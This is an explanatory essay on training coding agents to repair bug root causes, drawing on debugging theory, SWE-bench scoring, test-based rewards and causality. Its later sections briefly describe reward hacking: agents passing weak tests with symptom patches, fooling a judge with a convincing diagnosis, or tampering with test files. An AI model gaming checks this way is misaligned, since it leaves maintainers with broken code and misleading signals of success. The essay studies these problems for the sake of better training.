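# Training coding agents to fix root causes rather than symptoms

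## Defects, failures and how coding agents learn to repair them

A coding agent is a language model that completes a software task by reading, editing and running code over many steps. Much of the research on these agents concerns bug repair, in which the agent receives a bug report and returns a patch to the program. Researchers usually judge the patch by running tests, and they often use the same test results as the reward when they train an agent further. A patch can stop a failure either by correcting the faulty code or by adding a guard where the error appeared and leaving the faulty code unchanged. Tests often pass in both cases, and training on their results then rewards both kinds of patch equally.

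The vocabulary for this problem comes from an older field, the study of debugging.

### From defect to failure

In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003), the computer scientist Andreas Zeller traced every software failure through four steps. A programmer creates a defect, which is wrong or missing code. Some input then makes the program run that code. This produces a wrong program state, which Zeller calls an "infection". For instance, a variable may hold a value it should never hold. The wrong state spreads from one variable to the next until it results in a failure, which is visible misbehaviour such as a crash, a wrong output or a failing test.

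A defect doesn't always cause a failure. The defective code may never run, or may run only under conditions where it does no harm, or a later step may overwrite the wrong value before anyone sees it. A program without failures can therefore still have many defects. Every failure, however, can be traced back to some defect.

Debugging means tracing the chain of wrong values back from the failure to the defect. *Introduction to Debugging*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, describes starting at the failure, finding the earlier wrong value that produced the present one, and repeating until you reach a step that turns a correct state into a wrong one. The code behind that step is the defect. This is hard partly because there is so much to search. Zeller printed a picture of a single program state of the GNU C compiler, which contained 42,991 variables, and an actual run passes through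 millions or billions of such states. It is also not always clear whether a given value is wrong, because most programs have some specification of their inputs and outputs but none for what happens in between. Without a formal specification, as Zeller put it, "there are no errors, only surprises", so someone has to decide whether a surprising value is acceptable.

As a working definition, the root cause of a failure is the earliest place in the code under the maintainers' control where behaviour departs from what they intended. The limit to code they control covers a case Zeller raises, in which a function in a third-party library misbehaves, its owners refuse to change it, and the project has to adapt its own code. Not everyone accepts that a failure has a single root cause. A root-cause fix corrects the defect, eliminating every failure the defect produces without changing intended behaviour.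 A symptom patch stops the observed failure but leaves the defect in place. Zeller's glossary makes much the same distinction between a "fix", which removes the defect, and a "workaround", which does not.

The textbook chapter's running example is a short function that strips HTML tags from text but mistakenly strips double quotation marks too. The defect is a missing pair of parentheses. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so a condition meant for quotes inside tags applies to double quotes everywhere. An extreme symptom patch would check for the exact input in the failing test and return the expected answer, which the chapter jokingly presents as the devil's advice. Adding the parentheses fixes that failure and a second one that looked unrelated, in which the function left tags between quotation marks in place.

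### A settings loader and a scheduler

Few symptom patches are that crude. A more ordinary one can arise in a program that runs jobs and stops any that exceed a time limit. The program reads the limit as text from a settings file, and two modules use it.

```python
# settings.py
def load_timeout(text):
    if text.endswith("s"):              # "30s" gives 30
        return int(text[:-1])
    if text.endswith("m"):              # "2m" gives 120
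        return 60 * int(text[:-1])

# scheduler.py
def deadline(start, timeout):
    return start + timeout

# retry.py
def pause(timeout):
    return timeout / 10
```

According to the project's documentation, a number without a unit means seconds. A user writes "30" in the settings file. Because the text ends in neither "s" nor "m", the loader finishes without returning anything, so Python returns None, which means "no value". The program stores the None and crashes only later, when the scheduler tries to add it to a number. The user reports the crash and pastes in the error message, which names a line in scheduler.py.

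In Zeller's terms, the defect is the missing case in the loader, the wrong state is the None, and the failure is the crash, which happens in a different file from the defect. There are two obvious patches.

Patch A changes the scheduler, so that it treats None as 0:

```python
return start + (timeout or 0)
```

Patch B changes the loader, so that it reads "30" as 30 seconds:

```python
if text.isdigit():
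    return int(text)
```

Patch A replaces the crash with a less obvious failure, because a job that starts at second 100 now gets a deadline of 100 and times out immediately. The retry module, which reads the same setting, still crashes when it tries to divide None by 10. With Patch B, the deadline is 130 and the retry pause is 3 seconds.

*Introduction to Debugging* says that before anyone edits code, a diagnosis should explain how the failure came about and why that code is incorrect. Patch A addresses only the first of these. Changing the scheduler makes the crash disappear, so the scheduler is involved, but adding a time limit to a starting time is not incorrect.

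Whether tests reveal the difference depends on which tests there are:

| Test | Before any patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30s", job starts at 100: deadline is 130 | passes | passes | passes |
| "2m" loads as 120 | passes | passes | passes |
| "30": scheduler computes a deadline without crashing | fails | passes | passes |
| "30", job starts at 100: deadline is 130 | fails | fails (gives 100) | passes |
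| "30": retry pause is 3 seconds | fails | fails (crashes) | passes |

The third test translates the user's complaint directly into code, and it is the obvious one to write. A slightly different version that skips the settings file and passes None straight to the scheduler would reverse the verdict. Patch A would pass, and Patch B would crash because it doesn't change the scheduler.

### How an agent works through an issue

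An agent that repairs such a bug starts with an issue, which is a written report in the project's public tracker, and a copy of the repository, which holds all of the project's code. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the issue describes a symptom and may contain no hint of the cause. Agents spend much of their effort reconstructing what went wrong by reading code, adding print statements and writing small scripts that reproduce the failure.

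A coding agent works in a loop. In *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an open model this way, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and one tool call at each step. The call may list a directory, open or edit a file, or run a command such as the test suite. The model reads the text output and takes the next step, until it submits a patch or reaches the limit of 150 turns. The full record of these steps is called the trajectory. In the practice runs that Song and colleagues collected for training, most of the solved tasks took between 20 and 60 turns. Agentless, one of the five systems that Smytzek and colleagues tested, instead follows a fixed sequence. The model narrows the search from files to functions to lines, proposes several patches, and picks one by running tests and taking a majority vote.

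On the scheduler bug, an agent would probably open scheduler.py first, since it appears in the error message, and write a script that reproduces the crash. It can then add "or 0" to the offending line, rerun the script, see no crash and submit. Or it can trace where the None came from by finding the function's callers, opening settings.py and checking the loader against the documentation. Tracing the None takes more steps, and the script runs without crashing after either fix.

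### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The standard benchmarks for this kind of work descend from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which was built from real repairs. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of each change, and kept the case only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

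The agent gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, but not the maintainers' tests. After the agent submits a patch, the scoring program adds those tests to the code, applies the patch and runs two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the maintainers' own fix, and are meant to check that the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and should still pass. A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, with no partial credit.

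Jimenez and colleagues report that the median task has one fail-to-pass test, which checks the repair, and 51 tests that check existing behaviour still works. The scoring program runs only the test files that the maintainers changed in their pull request, so it doesn't check modules whose tests are in other files. When the task was built, the tests were tried against only one correct solution, the maintainers' own fix, which is called the reference patch.

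The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Scores have since risen so far that the benchmark is largely no longer useful for measuring frontier models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a top score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened by hand. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this subset in February 2026 because models had seen some of the solutions in training, and because 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The flaws found in the Verified audit were mostly tests that reject correct patches.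 Tests that accept wrong patches matter more for fixing root causes, and a project can easily have both kinds of test.

### A reward of 0 or 1

Training collections borrow the same scheme. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score here is the test result. For a patch *p*,

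R(p) = 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes with *p* applied, and R(p) = 0 otherwise.

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this binary reward "a standard recipe" for training software agents. Song and colleagues used it but halved the reward for a correct patch if the agent ran out of time or turns before submitting it. Their training algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task and makes the ones that beat the others' average more likely. This stage raised their 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%.

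Test-based rewards are appealing because running tests costs less than paying a reviewer, and a model cannot pass them with a persuasive explanation. But the reward depends only on whether the final patch passes the tests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that trajectories of very different debugging quality therefore get the same score. An agent that traced the None back to the loader and one that silenced the error in the scheduler after a glance at the message both get 1 if their patches pass.

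Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, treat the hidden tests as labels that can be wrong, and call a wrong patch with reward 1 a false positive. They audited SWE-Gym, a widely used training collection, and found that about a quarter of the passing patches from a small model were false positives. This figure is conservative, because a patch counted only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed some behaviour on which the old code and the reference patch agree. Zhang and colleagues note that this rule misses incomplete fixes. For example, running the program with the setting "30" would not count as evidence against Patch A, because the old code crashes there and Patch B gives 130, so the two disagree.

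Suppose the scheduler bug becomes a training task whose hidden tests are the first three in the table: two that must keep passing and one for the reported crash. Both patches pass, so R(A) = R(B) = 1. Within a group of attempts, the algorithm reinforces both patches equally, and if every attempt passes, the group provides no training signal. Which patch the model ends up writing more often then depends largely on which it already tends to write, and Patch A is next to the line in the error message. Adding either of the last two tests would reduce R(A) to 0, but a maintainer who has just repaired the loader and seen the crash disappear may have no reason to think of such a test.

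## Four views on how to get fixes at the source

The two missing tests would fix the reward for the scheduler task, but someone has to think of writing them. Researchers disagree about how much of the wider problem better tests can solve. Some would focus on improving tests and rely on better models for the rest. Others would reward the agent for diagnosing the failure, and others would use separate tools to produce the diagnosis and give it to the agent. Some engineers doubt that "root cause" is a sensible target at all. These positions overlap, and several of the papers below support more than one of them.

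### Better tests and better models

The case for tests is that a defect matters because some input triggers a failure, so a program that behaves correctly on every input has nothing left to fix, at least as far as its users can tell. Let D be the set of inputs the program should handle, f(x) the intended result for input x, and p(x) the result after the patch. The patch is correct if p(x) = f(x) for every x in D. A test suite checks this only on a small subset T of D. Symptom patches pass when T omits the inputs that would expose them, so the remedy is to include more of those inputs in T.

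This works on the scheduler bug without anyone mentioning causes. The number the user wrote is lost before the None reaches the scheduler, so no guard there can work out the right deadline. One test expects a deadline of 130 for "30", and another uses "45" to catch an agent that hard-codes 30 in the scheduler. An agent can hardly pass both tests without repairing the loader.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark tests fall short because maintainers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular patch, whereas a benchmark has to separate every correct fix from every incorrect one. Its example comes from Django, a web framework that had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The maintainers' patch converts the password to a string, but their test tried only a password that was already a string,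 so a patch without the conversion also passes. Yu and colleagues have a language model write wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then add tests that reject those patches. They also loosen any test that rejects a patch equivalent to the maintainers' own.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) applies this reasoning directly to symptom patches. In another Django task, the maintainers' tests checked the output of a function that escapes special characters but never ran the later code that processes web addresses. A patch could therefore fix the visible symptom but omit a change that the later code needed. The paper proposes adding tests that cover the unchecked path.

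In *Arctic-SWE*, a project led from the data company Snowflake, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument as it applies to training. They point out that whoever writes a test for a pull request already has the fix, so they usually write a regression test, which guards against the bug coming back, rather than a specification designed to reject wrong patches. They keep the pass/fail reward but repair the tests. To find the weak ones, an agent writes a plausible wrong patch and runs it through the same scorer that training uses. If the wrong patch gets full reward, the tests are too loose. They think loose tests also become more dangerous as training goes on, because the model tries a wider range of patches and is more likely to find a wrong one that gets rewarded.

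Staying with tests has practical advantages. Alibaba's Qwen Team writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that researchers widely regard test results as the most reliable reward for this kind of task, and that automated pipelines can build and run the tests at scale. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), Le, Shi and Xing criticise scoring by supplied tests alone but concede that it is "cheap and objective".

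The other half of the view is that stronger models help, because an agent that can easily work out where a wrong value came from has less need to settle for a guard. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier models can now locate nearly all faults by reading the source code, without running anything. The programs they studied were short and came with exact descriptions of what they should do, which real projects often lack. OpenAI argues that stronger models also make flawed tests easier to find, because they can inspect task descriptions, tests and patches in far more depth than was practical before. Its ideal is a test suite that sets "an implementation-agnostic standard", meaning one that any correct solution can meet.

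If this is right, better tests should make symptom patches rarer even when nobody asks the agent for a diagnosis, and outside help with diagnosis should matter less with each generation of models. The approach needs someone to write the better tests. Agents are the obvious candidates, but *TestSuiteBench* (2026) reports that the tests they write tend to pass correct programs but also many faulty ones.

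Tests of a program's outward behaviour can't catch some symptom patches. Suppose the loader had returned the text "30" unchanged instead of None. An agent could then convert the text to a number in both the scheduler and the retry module. Every job would run correctly, but the loader would still be wrong, and the next module to read the setting could fail. A test of the loader itself would expose this, but only if its author already suspected the loader. Someone who cares only about behaviour could reply that the patch is untidy but not incorrect. I think that reply is fair for the current program but weaker if later modules will read the setting.

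### Rewarding the diagnosis

Researchers who want to reward the agent's process argue that a test result carries too little information, however good the tests are. In *Orchard*, a training framework from Microsoft Research, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that outcome rewards give full credit to any passing patch, even if the agent ignored a failing check while producing it. They add that when every attempt at a task fails, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

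The second complaint follows from scoring each attempt against the average of its group. If eight attempts at a hard bug all fail, none beats the average, so training treats them alike, even though one may have traced the None back to the loader and slipped only in the last line of the fix, while another never opened the right file. *RLVP* (2026) bases its case on this situation, because the agent's conduct can be scored on every failed attempt. It describes better engineering habits as a "plausible precursor" to solving more tasks but does not equate the two.

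The first complaint is more relevant to symptom patches. *AgentLens* (2026) uses the term "lucky pass" for a patch that passes the tests but came from a poor process. This includes agents that retry blindly until something works and agents that find a fix quickly but never check it. In the case closest to Patch A, the agent repairs a surface symptom and passes because the tests don't cover the rest of the problem.

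Lucky passes like these do lasting damage when they become training data because, as Le and colleagues put it, each one teaches the model to produce more patches of the same superficial kind. Better tests would remove some of these false passes, but the trajectory contains evidence missing from the final patch. It records whether the agent reproduced the failure, which files it read before editing anything, and what it did when a check failed. A judge, usually another language model, can read and score this record.

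"Rewarding the diagnosis" only loosely describes what current systems do. The judge that Peng and colleagues use gives most weight to the tests and checks an agent ran on its own work, while Wu, Zhao and colleagues have the model compare attempts partly by whether the agent searched the right part of the code and gathered useful evidence. Checking one's work is a different skill from finding the cause, so an agent could write a careful test for the scheduler crash, add "or 0", see the test pass, and collect much of the reward for good conduct.

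On this view, if two copies of a model train on the same tasks with the same tests, and only one also gets a process reward, that copy should trace failures further back and write fewer symptom patches, especially on tasks with weak tests. It should also make progress on tasks that neither copy could solve at the start. A higher benchmark score alone would be weaker support, because it would show that process rewards help models pass tests, which is useful, but the complaint was that passing tests is not enough.

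### Computing the diagnosis

Program analysis can collect facts about what went wrong from a running program. Smytzek and colleagues argue that the agent should start with those facts, because if it tries to reconstruct them and fails, the repair fails too.

Fault localization, the older approach, finds the code responsible for a failure, usually as a ranked list of files, functions or lines. Smytzek and colleagues object that a ranking shows where to look without explaining why the program fails. Their example is a small function that should return the middle one of three numbers. The top-ranked line also runs in a passing test, where it does no harm. The failing run differs in that one of the numbers, y, is smaller than another, x, when the program reaches that line. Their tool therefore compares passing and failing runs and adds to the bug report a short sequence of the conditions and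 values that distinguish them.

For the scheduler bug, such a comparison would put the runs with "30s" and "2m" next to the run with "30". It would show that in the failing run the text ended in neither "s" nor "m", the loader returned None, and the scheduler then received it. An agent that has read this has little reason to stop at the line in the error message.

Computing the diagnosis also requires no language model, and any number of agents can use the same diagnosis without being retrained or modified. Daxerer and colleagues recount that earlier language models were poor at working out from source code what a program would do when it ran, so the builders of debugging systems gave them recorded runs or an interactive debugger. The models then had trouble operating the debugger, which is a reason to give an agent a finished diagnosis instead of another tool.

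Smytzek and colleagues acknowledge that their tool shows that certain conditions separate failing from passing runs, but not that one condition caused the next or that removing one would have prevented the failure. Showing either would take experiments that change the program's state mid-run, which the tool doesn't perform. The tool also needs a test that reproduces the failure before it can start, and many bug reports don't include one.

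If agents lack the evidence that comes from running the program, an agent given the diagnosis should repair more bugs than the same agent without it, even when the agent can run the tests itself. A diagnosis of a different bug shouldn't help, and a list of locations alone should help less than the full diagnosis. The advantage should be greatest when the failure appears far from the defect. But if models can soon do this reasoning from the source code alone, the advantage will shrink and the case for this view will be much weaker.

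### Giving up the root cause as the target

The remaining view comes from people who investigate outages in large computer systems. In Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), the engineer John Allspaw argued that in complex systems "there is no root cause", because a failure needs several causes and none is enough alone. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) restates this position, arguing that investigators should study unexpected interactions between parts of a system rather than look for the first cause in a chain.

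Both pieces are about whole systems, including the people and organisations that run them, so they don't automatically apply to a bug in a single function. But the scheduler crash similarly required a user who left out the unit, a loader that didn't handle the omission, and a scheduler that accepted whatever it received. Changing any one of these would have prevented the crash. The project's documentation makes the loader the right place for the fix. If the documentation hadn't covered this case, maintainers could reasonably have chosen either to reject "30" with a clear message at startup or to accept it.

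Good repairs of the same bug can also change different places in the code. For this reason, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, object to the usual practice of treating the places that one reference patch changed as the only right answer. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, likewise say that a correct patch can differ from the developers' version in both text and location. A reward for editing the same lines as the reference patch would therefore penalize some good repairs.

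One candidate to replace the root cause as the standard is the judgement of the people who will have to maintain the code. The research organisation METR took this approach in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked active maintainers to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Reviewers could reject a patch because it did not resolve the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written. A reviewer who saw "or 0" in the scheduler could reject it on any of these grounds without deciding what the root cause was.

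METR treats maintainer review as the real-world standard that automated grading only approximates, and it does not argue against fixing root causes. It cautions that this standard may change as agents write and review more of the code. *Merged, Not Measured (2026)*, a study of performance fixes, argues that whether a project merges an agent's patch is linked to how the project has treated that agent before. Acceptance may therefore also be a flawed measure, because it may reflect trust in the agent as much as the quality of the repair.

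People who hold this view should expect competent engineers to disagree more about the root cause of a failure than about whether a given patch is acceptable. They should also expect a model trained to match one reference location for the fix to miss some good repairs it would otherwise have found.

### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, and the methods combine fairly easily. A lab can give the agent a computed diagnosis to read before it starts work and use a reward to shape what it learns afterwards. The diagnosis even depends on tests, because the analysis needs both passing and failing runs.

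Tests and process rewards also work together, provided that tests determine whether a task is solved. Wu, Zhao and colleagues cap their adjustment so that every passing attempt still scores above every failing one. In their main setup, however, they adjust only the scores of failed attempts, so a sound fix and a lucky one get the same score if both pass. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) uses the test result to determine whether the agent solved the task, and a separate weight to determine which of its steps deserve credit. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), recommends more generally that designers base the reward on the result of running the code where this takes few resources, and add other signals where that result comes too rarely or too late to guide learning.

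Supporters of better tests and sceptics about root causes also agree that what the program does matters, and that a fix need not change a particular line. Yu and colleagues loosen tests that demand the maintainers' exact solution. Peng and colleagues, who do reward the process, show their judge the reference patch but instruct it not to grade how closely the agent's edit matches. Le and colleagues bring testing closer to review by scoring patches with developers' tests, which maintainers added alongside their own fix. A machine can run these tests thousands of times, but they capture only the part of a reviewer's expectations that the maintainers thought to write down.

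A cautious team could combine these methods: compute a diagnosis, let the agent repair the bug, run strengthened tests, have a judge compare the attempts that pass, and send the result to a reviewer. But each step takes money and time, and the views differ on which to prioritize.

### Where they part

Both diagnoses and behaviour are hard to judge when the correct answer is not well defined. To reward a correct diagnosis, a judge needs something to compare it with, and if two careful engineers would trace the crash to different places, any fixed answer penalises one of them. Judging behaviour avoids that problem, but someone still has to say what the program should have done, the f(x) in the formula above. Wu, Feng and colleagues note that when a patch behaves differently from the reference, only a judgement about the requirements can settle whether the difference is allowed. Running more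 tests samples more behaviour but doesn't make the expected answers right.

It also matters whether models or program analysis can find root causes. If models can find them by reading code, computing a diagnosis with program analysis mostly adds overhead. If only program analysis can find them, it is well worth the computation. If neither can do so reliably in large projects, agents will seldom earn a reward for correct diagnosis, and a judge will often have to guess whether an agent deserved it. This question is easiest to study in short programs with exact specifications, but the results there are probably the least informative.

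It also matters how often passing patches leave the defect in place. If they rarely do, adding a judge to every training run is hard to justify. Counting these patches requires a stricter standard than the tests they passed, and every available standard makes different errors. Comparison with a reference patch can flag harmless differences, extra tests miss whatever they don't cover, and reviewers reject patches for style. Security bugs may need a separate count, since many benchmarks for them check little more than whether one known input still crashes the program.

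It is also unclear how much a diagnosis helps the repair. An agent can understand a failure and still write a bad patch, and Daxerer and colleagues note that it can write a correct patch with only an imprecise idea of where the fault is. Studies have to separate the value of knowing the fault's location from the value of knowing the explanation. A study that counts only patches that pass the usual tests can show that a diagnosis helps agents pass those tests, but not that the extra patches repair the defect.

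The last dispute is over gaming. The Qwen Team argues that every way of checking a patch only approximates what people want, and that training widens the gap because the model learns to exploit whatever the check misses. In its analysis, tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people intend. Judge models cover more but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers have good coverage and are hard to fool, but they cannot read millions of attempts. A model that trains against a judge might learn to write a convincing account of the loader and then patch the scheduler anyway. An agent may also game tests by looking up the original fix or tampering with the test files. According to *SpecBench* (2026), richer tests help an agent that could already do the work properly and lacked only the signal, but they can backfire when the required behaviour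 is hard to get right.

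## Whether a failure has one root cause

Rewarding an agent for tracing the scheduler crash to the loader makes sense only if the loader is the cause and the scheduler is not. This is true under the working definition of a root cause, but that definition combines two requirements, that the code caused the failure and that the code was wrong. The scheduler's code also helped cause the failure, but it was not wrong.

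### Several changes would have prevented the crash

Zeller starts from the usual counterfactual account, in which a cause is an earlier event without which the effect would not have happened. This account suits programs unusually well because a programmer can rerun a program with one thing changed and see whether it still fails, which nobody can do with an election. Zeller concludes that you can't call something the cause of a failure until changing it has made the failure go away.

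By this test, the user's missing unit, the loader and the scheduler are all causes of the settings crash, and so is the electricity supply. Zeller shortens the list by looking for the smallest difference between the actual run and one that doesn't fail. This takes the electricity supply off the list but gives no reason to choose the loader, because Patch B's two added lines are a larger change than the few characters Patch A adds.

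More careful versions of the test exist. In the approach of Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, a situation is a set of variables, with equations for how each value depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version, under which X = x is a cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. X has some other value that would have prevented the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay frozen at the values they actually had.
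3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

For the scheduler bug, the equation is

crash = U and L and S,

where U means that the user left out the unit, L that the loader has no case for this, and S that the scheduler adds whatever it receives. Making any one of them false prevents the crash, so each is a cause. Halpern's example is a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. Halpern proves that anything that passes the simple counterfactual test is a cause under the original definition and both later revisions, so none of them singles out the loader.

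The added precision matters when a program has two defects and either alone would cause the failure. If lightning or the match alone would have burned the forest, the forest still burns when only one is removed, and under Halpern's definition the two together are the cause. If the scheduler also had a bug that replaced every time limit with None, the program would still crash after the loader was repaired, and an agent that judged its work only by rerunning the failing script might discard a correct repair. Zeller warns in his lecture slides *Fixing the Defect* that a failure that persists after a correction may have a second cause.

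The slides also show why being a cause is not enough. In one example, a program computes the wrong balance for account 123, and a programmer adds a line that adds 45.67 to that account. The failure disappears, but the programmer has not learned why the balance was wrong. Zeller therefore requires that every link in the chain from defect to failure hold a wrong value and that changing it make the failure go away. The None meets both conditions when it leaves the loader and again when it reaches the scheduler, so identifying the defect also requires finding where the chain starts.

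### Choosing among the causes

Finding the start of the chain requires a standard for what counts as wrong. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) repeats a complaint that software engineering has no particular definition of a fault, and points out that a program is faulty only relative to a set of requirements. Engineers can take those requirements into account in several ways.

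One approach is to look for the earliest deviation from the specification. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the agent to work upstream to the line where the program's state "first becomes wrong" and fix it there, and not to swallow exceptions, substitute default values or special-case the failing example. This approach works for the loader because the documentation defines what "30" means, but it works less well where nobody has specified the program's intermediate states.

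*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in libxml2, a library that reads XML files. After an error, one function leaves the reading position on a string one byte long. A second function moves the position back one place, to before the start of the string, and a third reads from there and crashes. The state first becomes wrong in the first function if the one-byte string is already a mistake, and in the second if it isn't.

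Two agents patched this bug, and both changed the second function. Kumushi, which Wang and colleagues built, limited the backward step so the position can never pass the start. OpenAI's Codex added checks that work only once the parser has marked its input as finished, so the faulty step can still happen before then. Human reviewers classed Kumushi's patch as a root-cause fix and Codex's as a symptom patch, but a reward based only on which function an agent edited would have scored them equally.

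Another approach is to ignore the chain and look for the smallest change that removes all the related failures. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) provides the mathematics. Let C(p) be the set of inputs on which program p meets its specification. A piece of code is a fault if replacing it can produce a program that meets the specification on every input in C(p) and at least one more. Patch A does not remove a fault in this sense, because a job with the setting "30" still gets the wrong deadline. Patch B does, because it adds every plain number to the set of inputs handled correctly.

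Even this definition doesn't always give one location. In an example from Diallo and colleagues, a program should add up items 1 to N of a list but adds items 0 to N−1. A programmer can change where the loop starts and stops, or change which item each pass reads. Either change makes the program correct, and the other piece of code is then no longer a fault. Making both changes breaks the program again. The two places are equally good ones to fix, and further investigation couldn't identify either as the real root cause.

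The definition is also lenient. A special case that returns 30 for the text "30" counts as removing a fault because it adds one input to the set. The requirement therefore has to cover all related failures, with the size of the change as a tiebreaker at most. Zeller recommends the most general fix available, even if it means rewriting other parts of the program.

The remaining approach is to find the code that broke a contract. A contract is what a piece of code may require from its callers and what it must provide in return. The loader's contract was to return a number of seconds for every documented setting, but it didn't for "30". If its documentation had specified that it returns None when there is no time limit, the scheduler would have been responsible for handling None.

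*Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) describes a bug of this type in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Code that combined matrices could produce the plain number 0 where it should have produced a matrix of zeros, and a later operation crashed. One agent converted the zeros into matrices at the point of the crash. Another changed matrix addition so that it returns a matrix of zeros instead of the number 0. The second repair is better because the sum of two matrices should be a matrix whichever function uses it.

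Contracts also help when the input is at fault. Wang and colleagues also discuss a bug in the audio library libsndfile, where the decoder assumes that the size of each block of sound data fits the number of channels, and a malformed file breaks that assumption. The reviewers considered it a root-cause fix to add a check in the function that prepares the file for reading, and a symptom patch to add a guard inside the decoding loop. The preparation function already validated another field from the same file, so rejecting bad files was part of its contract.

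I think the contract is the most useful of these criteria, because without one nobody can say which value was wrong or which inputs the program should handle. It also fits how people choose causes in everyday life. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) cites psychological research showing that people's judgements about causes depend partly on what they consider normal, and builds this into the formal theory. The loader stands out as the cause because it did something it wasn't supposed to do.

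The documented contracts of two functions can conflict. Suppose a loader's documentation allows it to return None, but the documentation of a scheduler that uses the result requires a number. Each function does what its documentation says, and the program still crashes. Tracing the value more carefully won't show which contract should change, so the maintainers have to decide.

### How far professionals agree

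Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, tested whether experienced engineers diagnose the same bug differently, as they would if the choice of cause were mostly a matter of taste. The study used 27 real bugs from find and grep, two widely used command-line programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. Eleven professional software engineers and one researcher worked through the bugs in random order, with a short report, the source code and a failing test for each. They had to name the code regions needed to explain each bug, describe its root cause and write a patch, which took them 29 working days in total.

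On average, about 85% of the participants gave essentially the same diagnosis. Those who agreed with the majority were also more confident, at 3.7 on a five-point scale compared with 2.4 for the others. For most bugs, more than three quarters of the participants independently named the same location as the most important one. Agreement was lower for the other locations. In the middle half of the bugs, between half and two thirds agreed on the second location, and between a third and a half agreed on the third. A typical diagnosis referred to about ten statements, usually in three or four separate regions of the code. The engineers therefore mostly agreed on how a failure came about, but their explanation seldom pointed to a single line of code.

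Participants' patches differed more. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant found a correct fix that was conceptually different from the developers' fix. One bug made the command for listing files less than two days old return files exactly two days old. A function read the minus sign in "-2" and moved a pointer past it, so the next call to the function started after the sign. Participants could fix this correctly by saving and restoring the pointer, by giving the first call a copy, or by moving the pointer back afterwards. An incorrect patch restored the pointer only for minus signs, which left "+2" broken.

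Of the 290 patches, 97% made the failing test pass, but only 63% passed the researchers' code review. Most of the 108 rejected patches broke something that had worked before. Another 22 were incomplete, and 7 changed something that should have been left alone, such as a third-party library. Nineteen, or about 7% of all 290, treated the symptom, even though the paid professionals who wrote them had just been asked to explain the root cause.

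Böhme and colleagues conclude that explaining a bug is not subjective. The evidence supports this for bugs like the ones they studied, in small sequential programs with a test that shows the expected behavior. Only 12 of the 89 engineers they invited finished the study, and the researchers themselves decided when two diagnoses were essentially the same.

Judging whether somebody else's patch fixes the root cause may be harder. Wang and colleagues had three security researchers label each patch independently. Pairs of researchers agreed 81% of the time on Codex's patches and 86% on Kumushi's. Because most patches were root-cause fixes, some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for Codex and 0.62 for Kumushi. A training reward based on one person's label would therefore be fairly noisy.

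### Five whys and their critics

Companies that run large online services usually investigate an outage with a written review, often called a postmortem. A common method is the five whys, which Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* traces to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of Toyota, in the 1930s. You ask why the problem happened, then why that happened, and so on until you reach a root cause, usually by the fifth question.

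For the scheduler, the answers might be that it received None, that the loader returned nothing for "30", that the loader's author handled only two formats, that no test covered the documented formats, and that the project doesn't require such tests. The first three answers are about the code and the last two are about how people work, and the method has no rule for where to stop.

Allspaw's Kitchen Soap post *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who calls the choice of which event starts a causal chain arbitrary. Investigators may stop at an event because it looks familiar, because it is the first one they can do something about, because they run out of information, or because blaming it is politically acceptable. Allspaw concludes that people construct causes rather than find them. Each "why" in the Five Whys also follows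 up only one answer, so he prefers to ask the people involved how they did the work.
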